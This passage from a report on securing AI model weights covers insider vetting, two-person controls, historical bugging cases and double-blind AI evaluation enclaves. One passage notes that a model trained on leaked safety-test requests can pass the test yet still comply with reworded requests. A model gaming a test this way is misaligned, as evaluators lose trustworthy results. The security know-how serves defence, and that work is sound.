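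Nobody has published evidence that an engineer abused the arrangement, so it was a weak safeguard but not a known theft. Still, the Pentagon's own IT agency learned of it from journalists, which is troubling. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work in July 2025. Two months later, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon began requiring escorts to be technically qualified in the system they open to others, and logs to identify both the escort and the person escorted. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that a law signed in December 2025 prohibits even indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

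An escort in a server hall can keep a technician away from the wrong rack, but an escort who doesn't know the equipment can't tell whether the technician is fitting the right part.

There seems to be no documented case of a technician stealing an AI model from a shared data centre. The closest well-documented case is sabotage at the network company Cisco. In September 2018, five months after resigning, Sudhish Ramesh got into Cisco's systems on Amazon's cloud and deleted 456 virtual machines. This took down more than 16,000 WebEx Teams accounts, some for up to two weeks. A court later sentenced him to two years in prison. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even the weakest attackers could feasibly get insights from former employees. A developer should cancel all of a person's keys, badges and passwords on the day they leave, including those the landlord issued.

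### Compartmentation and the atomic bomb

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, on a need-to-know basis, the principle behind compartmentation. Most workers at the uranium plants in Tennessee didn't know what they were making, and scientists needed permission to discuss their work with colleagues at other sites.

Klaus Fuchs was admitted to the American bomb project even though he had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. He was a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He came to America with a British team in late 1943, and Groves relied on British assurances that he was trustworthy. Fuchs worked on uranium separation in New York and then, from August 1944, on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico. He told Soviet couriers about both and gave them a detailed description of the bomb's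 design, which the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed. He is usually estimated to have saved the Soviets a year or two. American codebreakers found evidence against him in wartime Soviet telegrams, and he confessed in January 1950. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

Fuchs got around the compartments partly by moving between them, taking what he had learned in New York to Los Alamos. The laboratory was also one very large compartment. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that his scientists had to talk freely to solve the problem, and Groves accepted this in return for fences, censored mail and a remote site. AI research is likely to be difficult to compartmentalise too, because the people working on the hardest problems often need to know the most.

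Compartmentation also slowed the work. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the soldiers who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the work was for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. This is one man's recollection, and the team also improved its methods, but Feynman thought they did so because they understood the purpose. Secrecy was dangerous in Tennessee, where workers stored enriched uranium without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction, until the army let Feynman explain this to the people in charge.

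Unlike Groves, AI companies have to control what their internal coding assistants reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could reveal compartmented work to someone without permission to see it. The assistant therefore needs the same access limits as the person using it.

### Two people, logs and monitoring

Two-person integrity means that nobody is alone with a protected asset or performs a critical action alone. It works well against a lone thief but less well against a rival with two recruits. Suppose that 20 people share this duty and the rival has recruited two of them. If a lottery picks one pair for each day's shift, the chance that it picks those two on a given day is only 1 in 190. But over 250 working days, the chance that they share at least one shift is

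1 − (189/190)²⁵⁰ ≈ 73 percent.

In fixed pairs, the chance that the two recruits are partners is 1 in 19. However, fixed partners may become friends and cover for each other. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, suggests rotating duties to make collusion less likely. A developer can get most of the benefits of both fixed pairs and rotation by rotating people within two separately managed groups, such as engineers and security staff, and pairing one person from each. Two recruits in the same group would then never be on duty together.

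Copying the weights should need two people's approval as well. The developer can enforce this by splitting the decryption key K into a random number A and a second number

B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever the bits of the two numbers differ. Neither part reveals anything about the key on its own, but A ⊕ B gives K back. Dual approval fails if the second person approves requests out of habit, or if an unprotected copy of the weights exists somewhere else. The weights should rarely need to leave the site, so the approvers can afford to be slow and ask questions.

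Access logs help only if somebody reads them and they identify the right person. Ding's badge shows that a log can correctly record a badge and still mislead about who used it. A fingerprint or face scan at the door makes it harder to lend a badge, and comparing door logs with computer logins may reveal that somebody appears to be in two places at once.

Monitoring works best when there is already a reason for suspicion. General Electric began monitoring engineer Xiaoqing Zheng's computer after finding files on it that he had encrypted with software the company didn't supply. In January 2023, a judge sentenced him to two years in prison for conspiring to steal turbine secrets for China, according to UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023).

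Monitoring everyone is much less precise. Suppose a company of 2,000 people has one thief, and its software flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of honest employees each year. It will flag about 20 honest people and probably the thief. An alert is therefore a reason to look further, but very weak evidence of guilt. Personnel records can add context, because some insider crimes follow grievances or conflicts with colleagues. These records would have helped little with Fuchs, whose colleagues found him quiet and reliable.

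### Vetting and the five sensitivity levels

The SL5 draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to the protected models and critical infrastructure. The requirements increase with each level.

| | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and referees |
| Monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Intensive monitoring on compartmented systems |
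| Obligations | Standard confidentiality agreement | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |
| Entry to a Red Zone | Only with a SenL-5 escort | No escort, but never alone |

People at SenL-5 are called custodians. Whenever two people approve an operation on the weights, at least one must be a custodian. Everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, needs a custodian's continuous escort in a Red Zone, and the site must log everything they do there.

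These rules take a lot of staff time. If a site has ten two-hour repair visits a day and two custodians stay with each visitor, the visits take 40 custodian-hours, or five eight-hour shifts. A developer might do better to train a few custodians to make the repairs themselves.

Thiergart and colleagues consider this the strongest version of government clearances that a private company could feasibly run, but doubt that it is enough against a capable state. A company can check a candidate's degrees and talk to his former colleagues, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has approached him. In their draft, they suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers.

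Government vetting would help, but it can also fail, as it did when Britain cleared Fuchs. More recently, Jian Zhao, an American soldier with a security clearance, admitted to helping sell military secrets to buyers in China, according to the Vietnamese news report *Lính Mỹ thừa nhận bán thông tin quân sự* (Soha). A former soldier had recruited him. Vetting examines a person's past, and people can change after they are cleared.

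### Fairness, privacy and lost talent

Strict vetting can easily become suspicion of foreign-born staff. Under its China Initiative, launched in 2018, the US Justice Department charged dozens of professors and professionals with offences linked to China. Prosecutors later dropped some of the cases, but even a dropped case can do lasting harm to a career. The department closed the programme in 2022 amid criticism that it was biased.

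Defenders of strict vetting reply that some governments can pressure their citizens. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. But this argument is about whom a government can pressure, and birthplace is a poor guide to that. A rule against foreign-born scientists would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, along with Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who were central to the project, but would still have admitted Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Americans who also spied for the Soviet Union there. It would be fairer to ask everyone with the same access the same questions about debts, outside businesses and relatives whom a state could threaten, and to offer help to anyone under pressure.

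Employment law supports the same approach. American employers generally can't reject people because of their national origin, and usually can't insist on citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it. The draft's *Open Questions* include how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether close monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Illinois requires employers to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans.

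Monitoring also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong, and it may drive away staff who have other offers. The best response is to limit the closest monitoring to custodians and their work systems. The developer can also tell custodians about the monitoring beforehand and let them answer an accusation before it does anything more than briefly suspend their access.

Excluding all foreigners would be far harder. Schneier (2025), in *Another Supply Chain Vulnerability*, responded to the digital-escort story by noting that making anything US-only is hard and often infeasible. Restricting access to the weights to a short list of custodians avoids much of this difficulty, because most researchers never need to touch the machines that hold them. It does less to protect researchers' insights. Protecting those depends partly on the staff's loyalty, which a site is likely to lose if it treats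 some of them as suspects.

### Who may enter the leased halls

In the invented example, only the developer's own custodians should be able to open the two halls, always in pairs, with one from engineering and one from security. The landlord will want a key for emergencies, and firefighters shouldn't have to wait for an escort. The developer can agree to a sealed key that sets off an alarm when used, and inspect the hall after any use before putting the servers back into service.

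The developer should arrange the work so that the landlord's technicians rarely need to enter the halls. Pumps, breakers and valves can go in a plant room outside. When a server breaks, custodians can remove its disks and take the server to a repair room, so the vendor's engineer never sees the cluster. This also keeps outsiders away from protected servers, where physical access could undermine attestation. If a technician must enter, at least one escort should understand the equipment well enough to stop the job.

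The landlord has to vet its own staff, because it employs them and the developer has no right to search their records. The lease can require agreed checks and a list of named technicians, with notice of any change, and can give the developer the right to turn someone away. The same conditions should apply to the landlord's subcontractors. The developer could also ask for technicians who don't work on the affiliate's floor, although a small building may not have enough staff for that.

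Vetting does not protect against orders from the host government, so the developer should never leave even an honest local worker alone in a hall. It should also give the landlord's staff a confidential number to call if the tenant upstairs asks about the halls below or offers them money, and make sure that nobody loses work for calling.

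## Tampered buildings and hardware, and the lessons of counterintelligence

Counterintelligence is the work of finding out who is spying on an organisation, how and why, and using that knowledge against the spies, whereas security means keeping intruders out, whoever they are. If a technician reports that the tenant upstairs has been asking about the halls below, the developer learns that somebody may be trying to get in, although the report itself doesn't keep anyone out.

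Security and counterintelligence can conflict. A security officer who finds a hidden microphone will want to remove it at once. A counterintelligence officer may want to leave it there to feed false information through it or see who comes to change the battery, but while it stays there it may also pick up true information.

Attackers tamper with buildings and hardware before the defender has anything to secure, altering a wall during construction or a server on its way to the site. The best-documented cases come from Moscow, where American diplomats worked for decades in buildings that a hostile host had supplied.

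### A gift to the ambassador

In August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. The carving, which contained a listening device, later hung in his residence.

The device had no battery and no wires. According to the CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal*, Soviet agents beamed a radio signal at it from a car parked outside. Sound in the room moved a thin membrane in the device, which changed the signal it reflected. A receiver outside could turn that signal back into speech. When the beam was off, the device transmitted nothing, so a search for transmitters could not detect it.

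NSA's *"The Thing" and I* describes how the Americans found the bug. In 1951, an officer picked up a conversation from the ambassador's office on a radio receiver. His assistant then walked around the office announcing which corner he was in, and the signal soon vanished. Technicians took the room apart and found nothing. A metal detector check of the carving that year also found nothing.

Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, was more careful in September 1952. He moved into the residence as a house guest, had his equipment smuggled in, and arranged for the ambassador, George Kennan, to dictate a fake classified memo. Bezjian picked up Kennan's voice from the attic and followed the signal to the carving while Kennan kept talking.

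The CIA says the device worked for six years. The State Department's security service thinks it was installed shortly before a new ambassador arrived in 1949, though the cavity in the carving was larger than the device needed and may once have held an earlier model. Within six weeks of receiving the device, the US Naval Research Laboratory had built equipment to detect others like it. The US government kept the discovery secret until May 1960, when it needed an answer to Soviet complaints about American spy flights.

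### The typewriters

In 1983, a friendly government warned the United States that it had found a Soviet device in its own embassy. President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, a secret plan to replace the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines at NSA headquarters. According to *Learning from the Enemy*, an NSA history (Maneki, 2012), the agency took about ten tons of equipment into the embassy and brought eleven tons out.

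A team of about 25 people X-rayed each item and compared the images with X-rays of a normal one. On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an electric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits hidden in a metal bar. The NSA found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate. The first had arrived in 1976, so the operation had gone undetected for about eight years.

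These typewriters printed with a ball covered in letters, and small metal arms turned the ball to the right letter. Soviet engineers had installed arms with magnetic tips. Sensors in the bar detected which arms moved at each keystroke, and a transmitter sent the results to a listening post in short radio bursts. The Soviets probably altered the typewriters in customs, which would have taken a skilled technician about half an hour for each.

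The operators could switch the devices off during a sweep, and they hid the transmissions among television signals. American searchers also made mistakes. One who examined typewriters in 1978 X-rayed only the power parts because he assumed that any device would draw on the machine's electricity, but the implants at that time ran on batteries.

### A building full of devices

Construction of a new American embassy in Moscow began in 1979. Under a 1972 agreement, described in the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the host country built the foundations and structure from its own materials. The Soviet Union took far more care with the embassy it was building in Washington on the same terms. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compared the two sites.

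| | Soviet site in Washington | American site in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Only concrete poured on site | Parts precast elsewhere, with no American watching |
| Plans | Rooms marked only "office area" | Nearly every office named |
| Materials | Work often stopped if there were doubts | Looser checks, to keep up the pace |
| Supervision | About 30 people for 100 workers | 20 to 30 people for 600 to 800 workers |
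| Cameras | Inside and outside the buildings | Soon out of action after "mishaps" |

The Soviets therefore had one supervisor for every three or four workers, while the Americans had one for every 20 to 40. *The Secrets of Mount Alto* (Kessler, 1987) reports that the Soviets also began inspecting every inch of building material after they found a bug in a toilet partition delivered to their site.

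American agencies had signs of trouble by 1982, but Soviet workers stayed on the site until 1985. Inspectors then found devices throughout the structure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), workers had turned steel reinforcing bars into transmitters and mixed loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse detectors. Intelligence sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny U.S. Embassy 'Bugs' Called Decoys for Big Ones* said that hundreds of small bugs were decoys and that the pillars, walls and floors were the real listening devices. Their claim is hard to check because the technical details were classified.

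Nobody could be sure of having found all the bugs. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, handed over the plans of the bugging, but the American ambassador told him that people would assume he had kept a quarter of it back. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices* reports that the administration had chosen to rebuild completely because it considered safe rooms or partial demolition less secure. The government eventually settled for partial demolition. American contractors with top-secret clearances removed the top floors and built four new ones for sensitive work, using materials that armed guards escorted from Finland. The embassy opened in 2000 and cost more than $370 million.

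### Guarding what comes in

An AI site takes in far more equipment than an embassy, and its daily repairs require constant deliveries. A modern AI rack can weigh well over a ton, so everything the NSA brought back from Moscow would weigh less than ten such racks.

Sealing shipments is still practical at this scale, since a seal costs little compared with a crate of servers. The NSA coated components with a material that would show tampering, packed equipment in bags that nobody in the Soviet Union could copy, and put microscopic marks on the staples of the crates. Light sensors recorded when anyone opened a trailer door. A developer can use similar measures, provided that someone at the loading dock checks each seal against a record sent separately. People also have to understand what the packaging is for. Maneki describes a naval custodian who had emptied a tamper-proof canister of code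 keys and said the plastic bags it came in were great for storing fish bait.

Seals don't help if the attacker got to the equipment before it was packed. Buying at random makes such an attack harder, because the attacker doesn't know which unit the target will receive. If he has altered 10 of the 10,000 servers in a warehouse, a customer who picks 100 at random has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one of them. If the crates already carry the customer's name, the attacker has to alter only one to be sure that the customer receives an altered server.

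Random buying works well for cables, switches and power strips, but poorly for accelerators, because a developer orders them by the thousand from suppliers who know where they are going. The developer can instead buy spare parts months ahead, lock them up and draw lots for which machine each one goes into, so that an attacker can't aim an altered part at the server that holds the weights.

Measuring firmware scales best, since a computer can check every server at every startup. But it finds changes only in the code it measures, so it would miss a device like the one in the carving or a microphone hidden in a server's case.

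### Opening some of the servers

To find extra hardware, somebody has to look inside the servers. If it takes four hours to open, X-ray and reassemble a server, checking 10,000 of them takes 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work. Opening a server also creates a chance to damage or tamper with it. Inspectors can therefore realistically open only a random sample.

If a share *p* of the servers has been altered and the developer inspects *n* servers at random, the chance of finding at least one altered server is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for hostile insiders.

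| Share altered | 300 inspected | 3,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% |

Finding one tampered device helps a great deal, because the developer then knows what to look for. The first discovery in the GUNMAN equipment led inspectors to ten more bugged typewriters still in use in Moscow and Leningrad.

Sampling works well against an attacker who alters many servers, for instance at a factory, but it can easily miss one who alters a single well-chosen server. The developer should therefore inspect every one of the few machines that hold finished weights or encryption keys, and sample the rest.

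The formula also assumes that an inspector always recognises an altered server. If he recognises only half of them, and 1 server in 1,000 is altered, inspecting 3,000 servers has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, not 95. The technician in 1978 could have inspected every typewriter in the embassy without finding anything, because he X-rayed the wrong parts.

An inspector also needs a trusted sample for comparison. NSA took apart and X-rayed the new equipment before sending it to Moscow, so it had a record of how each item should look when it came back. Even so, its engineers argued over whether the first suspicious typewriter was bugged, since some models had memory that could explain extra circuits. Server makers also change components during production, so legitimate differences will be common. A developer should get its reference servers from several batches and dealers, because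 a sample from an altered batch would make the alteration look normal.

Daily repairs soon make a one-time inspection out of date. A site that installs 20 replacement units a day takes in 7,300 a year. A small team could open and inspect one in ten, or two a day. If 1 in 1,000 replacements is altered, the team has about a 52 percent chance of finding at least one altered unit within a year.

Sites can also replace hardware less often. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) outlines a special-purpose AI data centre with restricted physical inputs, few people on site and service that may be intermittent. A site that tolerates interruptions can leave a broken server switched off until an inspected spare is ready, but this is harder for a training cluster.

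### Sweeps and inspectable space

Technicians sweep a room by looking for radio transmissions or for the electronic parts inside a hidden device. Both methods work poorly in a running server hall, which is full of radio noise and electronics, much like the Moscow concrete with its scattered diodes. The best time to sweep a hall is before the servers arrive, when the floor panels and ceiling tiles can come out. Meeting rooms are easier to search and need it more often. A sweep team should also arrive unannounced and keep a normal-sounding conversation going during the search, as Bezjian did, because an operator who suspects a search can switch off the device.

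An inspectable space is the area around sensitive equipment where eavesdropping isn't practical, or where the defender has the legal right to find and remove a device. The early TEMPEST zones around American cipher centres had a similar purpose. The Americans had no legal right to find and remove devices in the Moscow street where the agents parked their car. A developer with its own campus can buy and patrol a strip of land, at a cost that hardly depends on how many servers are inside. In a shared building, the inspectable space may end at the developer's own wall.

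### Bait and the Farewell affair

Bait makes an attacker reveal himself, as Kennan's fake memo did. An AI company can easily copy the idea by storing a file of random numbers under the name of a finished model, where no legitimate program has any reason to read it. Opening the file sets off an alarm, and false alarms should be rare even at a very large site.

Marking each copy of a document differently helps to trace a leak. If the wording can take one of two forms in *n* places, the developer can make 2ⁿ different copies, so eight places are enough for 256 people. When GUNMAN reached the television news in 1985, the director of the CIA demanded a list of everybody NSA had briefed, then gave up because there were too many. A different small detail in each briefing might have narrowed the list. However, a thief who compares two copies can find the marks and may remove them.

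False material is meant to harm whoever steals it. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel codenamed Farewell, gave French intelligence 4,000 documents on the Soviet programme to steal Western technology, including a list of what the KGB still wanted. Weiss, who was then on the US National Security Council staff, recounts in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that in January 1982 he proposed to the head of the CIA that the United States supply some of these items, altered so that they would seem genuine but fail later. He says that altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and bad plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He thought the plan would work even if the KGB learned of it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen.

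Weiss doesn't mention an explosion. That part of the story comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary and Weiss's colleague on the council staff. Reed wrote that in 1982 sabotaged control software caused a huge pipeline explosion in Siberia that was visible from space. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) repeats the story but acknowledges that it relies largely on Reed's recollections and that the archive had found no government documents on the explosion.

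Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the region where the explosion would likely have occurred, contradicts Reed. He says in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that he knew of only one gas explosion there that year, in April near Tobolsk, and that a government commission blamed poor construction. The pipe lacked weights and a bend to absorb changes in temperature, so it rose out of the marsh on a warm day and snapped in the cold that night. Workers repaired the damage in a day.

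Pchelintsev had a motive to deny that the CIA had fooled his service. But if his date is right, the Americans had about three months after Weiss's proposal to alter the software, let the KGB steal it and wait for it to fail, which seems too short. The deception programme itself is much better supported because Weiss took part in it, although he also helped to plan it and may have overstated its success. The explosion remains unproven and is a poor basis for policy.

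A private developer should avoid material designed to cause damage, because it could hurt bystanders or end up in the developer's own work. A false training recipe that only wastes a rival's time is safer, but it still has to be kept where honest researchers never look.

### Construction rules and foreign parts

The SL5 draft adapts its building rules from ICD 705, the US directive on secure rooms for intelligence work. Its chapter *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* requires the walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone to form one continuous barrier, including where pipes and cables pass through. It allows windows only where safety codes require them, and they must not open. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is outside approved containers, and within 15 minutes if it is locked inside them. Bugging a typewriter took half an hour, so guards responding within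 five minutes would have arrived in time to interrupt it.

A government accredits its own secure rooms, but the draft gives that job to a company's chief security officer or site security manager. This is convenient for a private developer, but the person deciding works for a company that wants the building to open. The American standards behind the draft call for a construction security plan, which covers who works on the site and how materials reach it. Judging by the Moscow embassy, construction security matters at least as much as the design of the finished room.

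For hardware, the draft's *Security Architecture Overview* calls for developers to rank components by importance, keep lists of approved manufacturers, use more than one supplier where feasible, and pass the same requirements down to subcontractors. It also includes inspections for counterfeits and tampering. These rules suit a large site because much of the work is done once per supplier rather than for every server.

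AI data centres depend on some components made in China, according to IAPS. It warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and considers Chinese-made parts especially risky but doesn't assume that others are safe. IAPS wants governments to map these dependencies and move the supply elsewhere, though the US government has shelved its own proposed limits on Chinese equipment in data centres. Changing the country of origin doesn't rule out tampering, since the embassy's typewriters were compromised even though they were American.

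### Is anyone doing this to servers?

Sceptics point out that the public evidence of hardware implants in commercial servers is thin. The most famous claim came from Bloomberg, which reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on Supermicro circuit boards used by Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, though Bloomberg stood by its story. Sceptics add that spies can usually get what they want through a software flaw or a stolen password, without the expense of a custom chip or the risk of leaving one behind as evidence.

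SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports that Lava Labs ranked tampered firmware and hardware first among ten risks, and supply-chain attacks fifth. The ranking mainly reflects how severe an attack would be, so it doesn't address the sceptics' doubts.

There is better evidence that tampering in transit is feasible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe NSA staff intercepting shipments of ordinary commercial network equipment, installing implants and sending the equipment on to the intended targets. No one has shown that a state has done this with AI servers.

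The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those who find implants tend to keep quiet about them. The Americans said nothing publicly about the carving for nearly eight years. Companies may not report break-ins either. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. GUNMAN began with a warning from another victim, and IAPS recommends that AI companies and governments share reports of incidents and near misses.

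The sceptics are probably right that most developers should fix their passwords and management networks before they look for tampered hardware. Seals, firmware checks and inspections of a small random sample of hardware are still worth having, because they cost little and also catch counterfeit or faulty parts. X-raying thousands of servers makes sense only for a developer that expects a state to try to tamper with them.

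### Halls that someone else built

In the invented example, the leased halls were finished before the developer arrived, so it couldn't supervise the concrete work. Like the Americans in 1985, it has a structure that it didn't build and can't fully search. It should strip and sweep the empty halls before installing anything, then treat the walls as untrustworthy and hold sensitive conversations elsewhere. For the servers that hold finished weights, it could build a free-standing shielded room inside one hall from materials that its own staff have bought and escorted.

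The developer can't inspect the affiliate's floor, because a landlord won't normally let one tenant search another's rooms. But it can ask for the right to inspect the shared shafts and the gap between the floors without notice.

A small amount of marked information could also reveal who is talking to the affiliate. The developer might give the landlord's office and the cooling contractor different code names for the same project. If the affiliate's staff ever use one of the names, the developer will know which of the two to investigate first. Until then, it should keep both names in use.

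## Evaluation sites used by several parties

The outside evaluator is the only neighbour in the leased halls that the developer has invited. The developer wants it to test the model, but each still has things to keep secret from the other.

### Two-way secrecy

The developer must hide its model from the evaluator, the evaluator must hide its questions and answers from the developer, and both must hide the results from anyone else who uses the site. Suppose the developer brings a model *m*, the evaluator brings a test *t*, and they have agreed to release a result f(*m*, *t*). The evaluator learns nothing more about the model if

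view_E(m, t) = view_E(m′, t) whenever f(m, t) = f(m′, t),

that is, if two models with the same result look identical to the evaluator. The developer learns nothing more about the test if two tests with the same result look identical to the developer. Everyone else at the site should see the same thing whatever the model and the test are.

This definition doesn't protect the result, so the parties have to choose carefully what the result will include. A single score reveals little, but a full record of the answers may reveal the questions to the developer and gives the evaluator material for imitating the model.

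Even single scores can mislead if a developer collects many and publishes only the best. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study in which one frontier developer tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best scorer. If all 27 were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best scorer would appear about 2 points better than it was. An evaluator should therefore limit how many attempts each developer gets.

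### What each leak costs

A rival that obtains leaked weights avoids the cost of training, and leaked questions no longer test a model fairly. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a Google DeepMind post, compares such a test to an exam that a student has seen in advance. If a model can answer 60 of 100 questions without having seen them, but has memorised 20 of them from its training data, it will score about 68.

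Training a model on the test's contents does the most harm in a safety test. If a developer trains its model to refuse the exact requests in the test, the model will pass, but it may still comply when someone words the same request differently.

Such leaks are common. One study that Trask and colleagues cite found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Another found that leaks raise scores more when more material leaks and when the model is larger.

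An evaluator can protect itself by using each question only once. If it has 10,000 questions and uses 500 per test, it can run 20 tests, enough for a year if four developers each release five models a year. It can also look for leaks by keeping some questions in reserve. Suppose it randomly splits 1,000 questions in half, and a model scores 80 percent on the half developers have seen and 70 percent on the half they haven't. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

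The results are valuable too. A rival could use them to learn how good an unreleased model is, and a criminal could use a list of requests that got past the model's safeguards.

### Three ways to run a test

In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends each question over an encrypted connection to the developer's servers, which decrypt it and pass it to the model. The evaluator then scores the answer on its own machines. The weights stay with the developer, but the developer can read the questions. Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and promises to keep no logs have long kept such questions confidential. However, the evaluator can't check that the developer keeps those promises, and a log kept by mistake may end up in training data. The evaluator also can't be sure which model is answering.

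This arrangement also prevents the evaluator from running tests that require looking inside the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that even researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, receive no information about how developers train those models.

Second, the evaluator can work inside the developer's site. The developer vets the evaluator's staff, gives them accounts, and lets them test a copy of the model that stays in the building. The staff can then read or change the model's internal calculations. The developer protects the weights much as it does from its own employees, with escorts, logs and a cap on outgoing data. But the questions are less safe than before if the scoring program and the answers are also on the developer's machines. The evaluator can protect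 stored questions by keeping them in its own locked rack, but it still has to send each one to the model.

Few outside evaluators get access to frontier weights. Trask and colleagues say that this access tends to go to evaluators with close ties to the developer. They know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of the weights so that the evaluator could keep its questions secret from the developer.

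The third arrangement puts both sides' secrets in a protected environment that, ideally, neither controls. Trask and colleagues describe it roughly as follows.

1. One party starts a server with confidential computing. It keeps the power to switch the server off, but gets no other privileges.
2. Both parties check the server's attestation report to confirm which software it is running.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
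4. Each party uploads its secrets and its own program over an encrypted connection.
5. Each reviews the other's program and approves the run.
6. The server runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The fifth step is the hardest because the programs themselves may contain secrets, such as how the developer's model is built. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its program if the server confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list might include adding and multiplying arrays of numbers, but nothing that can send data over a network. Each party then knows that the other's hidden code can't leak its secrets, without knowing what that code does.

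A developer could also misuse the power to switch off the server by stopping a test that is going badly and asking for another. The parties should agree beforehand to report every interrupted run.

| Arrangement | Who could see the questions | Who could copy the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the service | Developer | Developer only | The evaluator has to trust promises about logs |
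| Working inside the site | Developer, if it runs the machines | Developer, and evaluator staff who get past its controls | Each party depends on the other's good conduct |
| Joint protected environment | Evaluator only, if the hardware holds | Developer only, if the hardware holds | Anyone with physical access to the server |

### The enclave pilots

OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the PySyft software used in the third arrangement, first tried it between two organisations in 2024. Its partners were Anthropic and staff from UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The test used stand-ins for both sides' secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset replaced UK AISI's questions. Both ran on a protected server in Microsoft's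 cloud with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, and people spent the rest, about 96 percent, writing, reviewing and approving. Two organisations completed the process in the pilot, but neither had real secrets at stake, so the pilot didn't show whether they would trust it with any. The evaluator could also see the model's structure.

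The next pilots, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, used real secrets and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions that the industry group MLCommons had kept in reserve and never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

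That is a real advance, but the environment was not independent of Google. The server was in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. They also had to drop part of the fifth step, because the model used proprietary code that they couldn't rewrite in time. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code.

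Trask and colleagues overstate the protection when they argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chipmaker to break it, and couldn't recover the data even by inspecting the memory. The server used Intel's TDX, and the attack on TDX by Chuang and colleagues, described earlier, needed physical access and control of the host's software but no help from Intel. A cloud operator has both. There is no sign that Google attacked the server, and it would have had little reason to risk its reputation over a set of test questions. Still, the evaluators were relying on Google's honesty as well as on the hardware, so a third company's cloud would have been a better place for the test.

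The method also has to work for larger models. The GPU in these pilots has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model in the leased halls would need at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. Timing differences in the traffic between many GPUs could then reveal something about the model, a problem that the 2024 pilot's report lists for future research. Both teams report a slowdown of under 5 percent, though Asad and Grunseid found a far larger one with standard software. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both parties, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

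### When the evaluation site is the hostile neighbour

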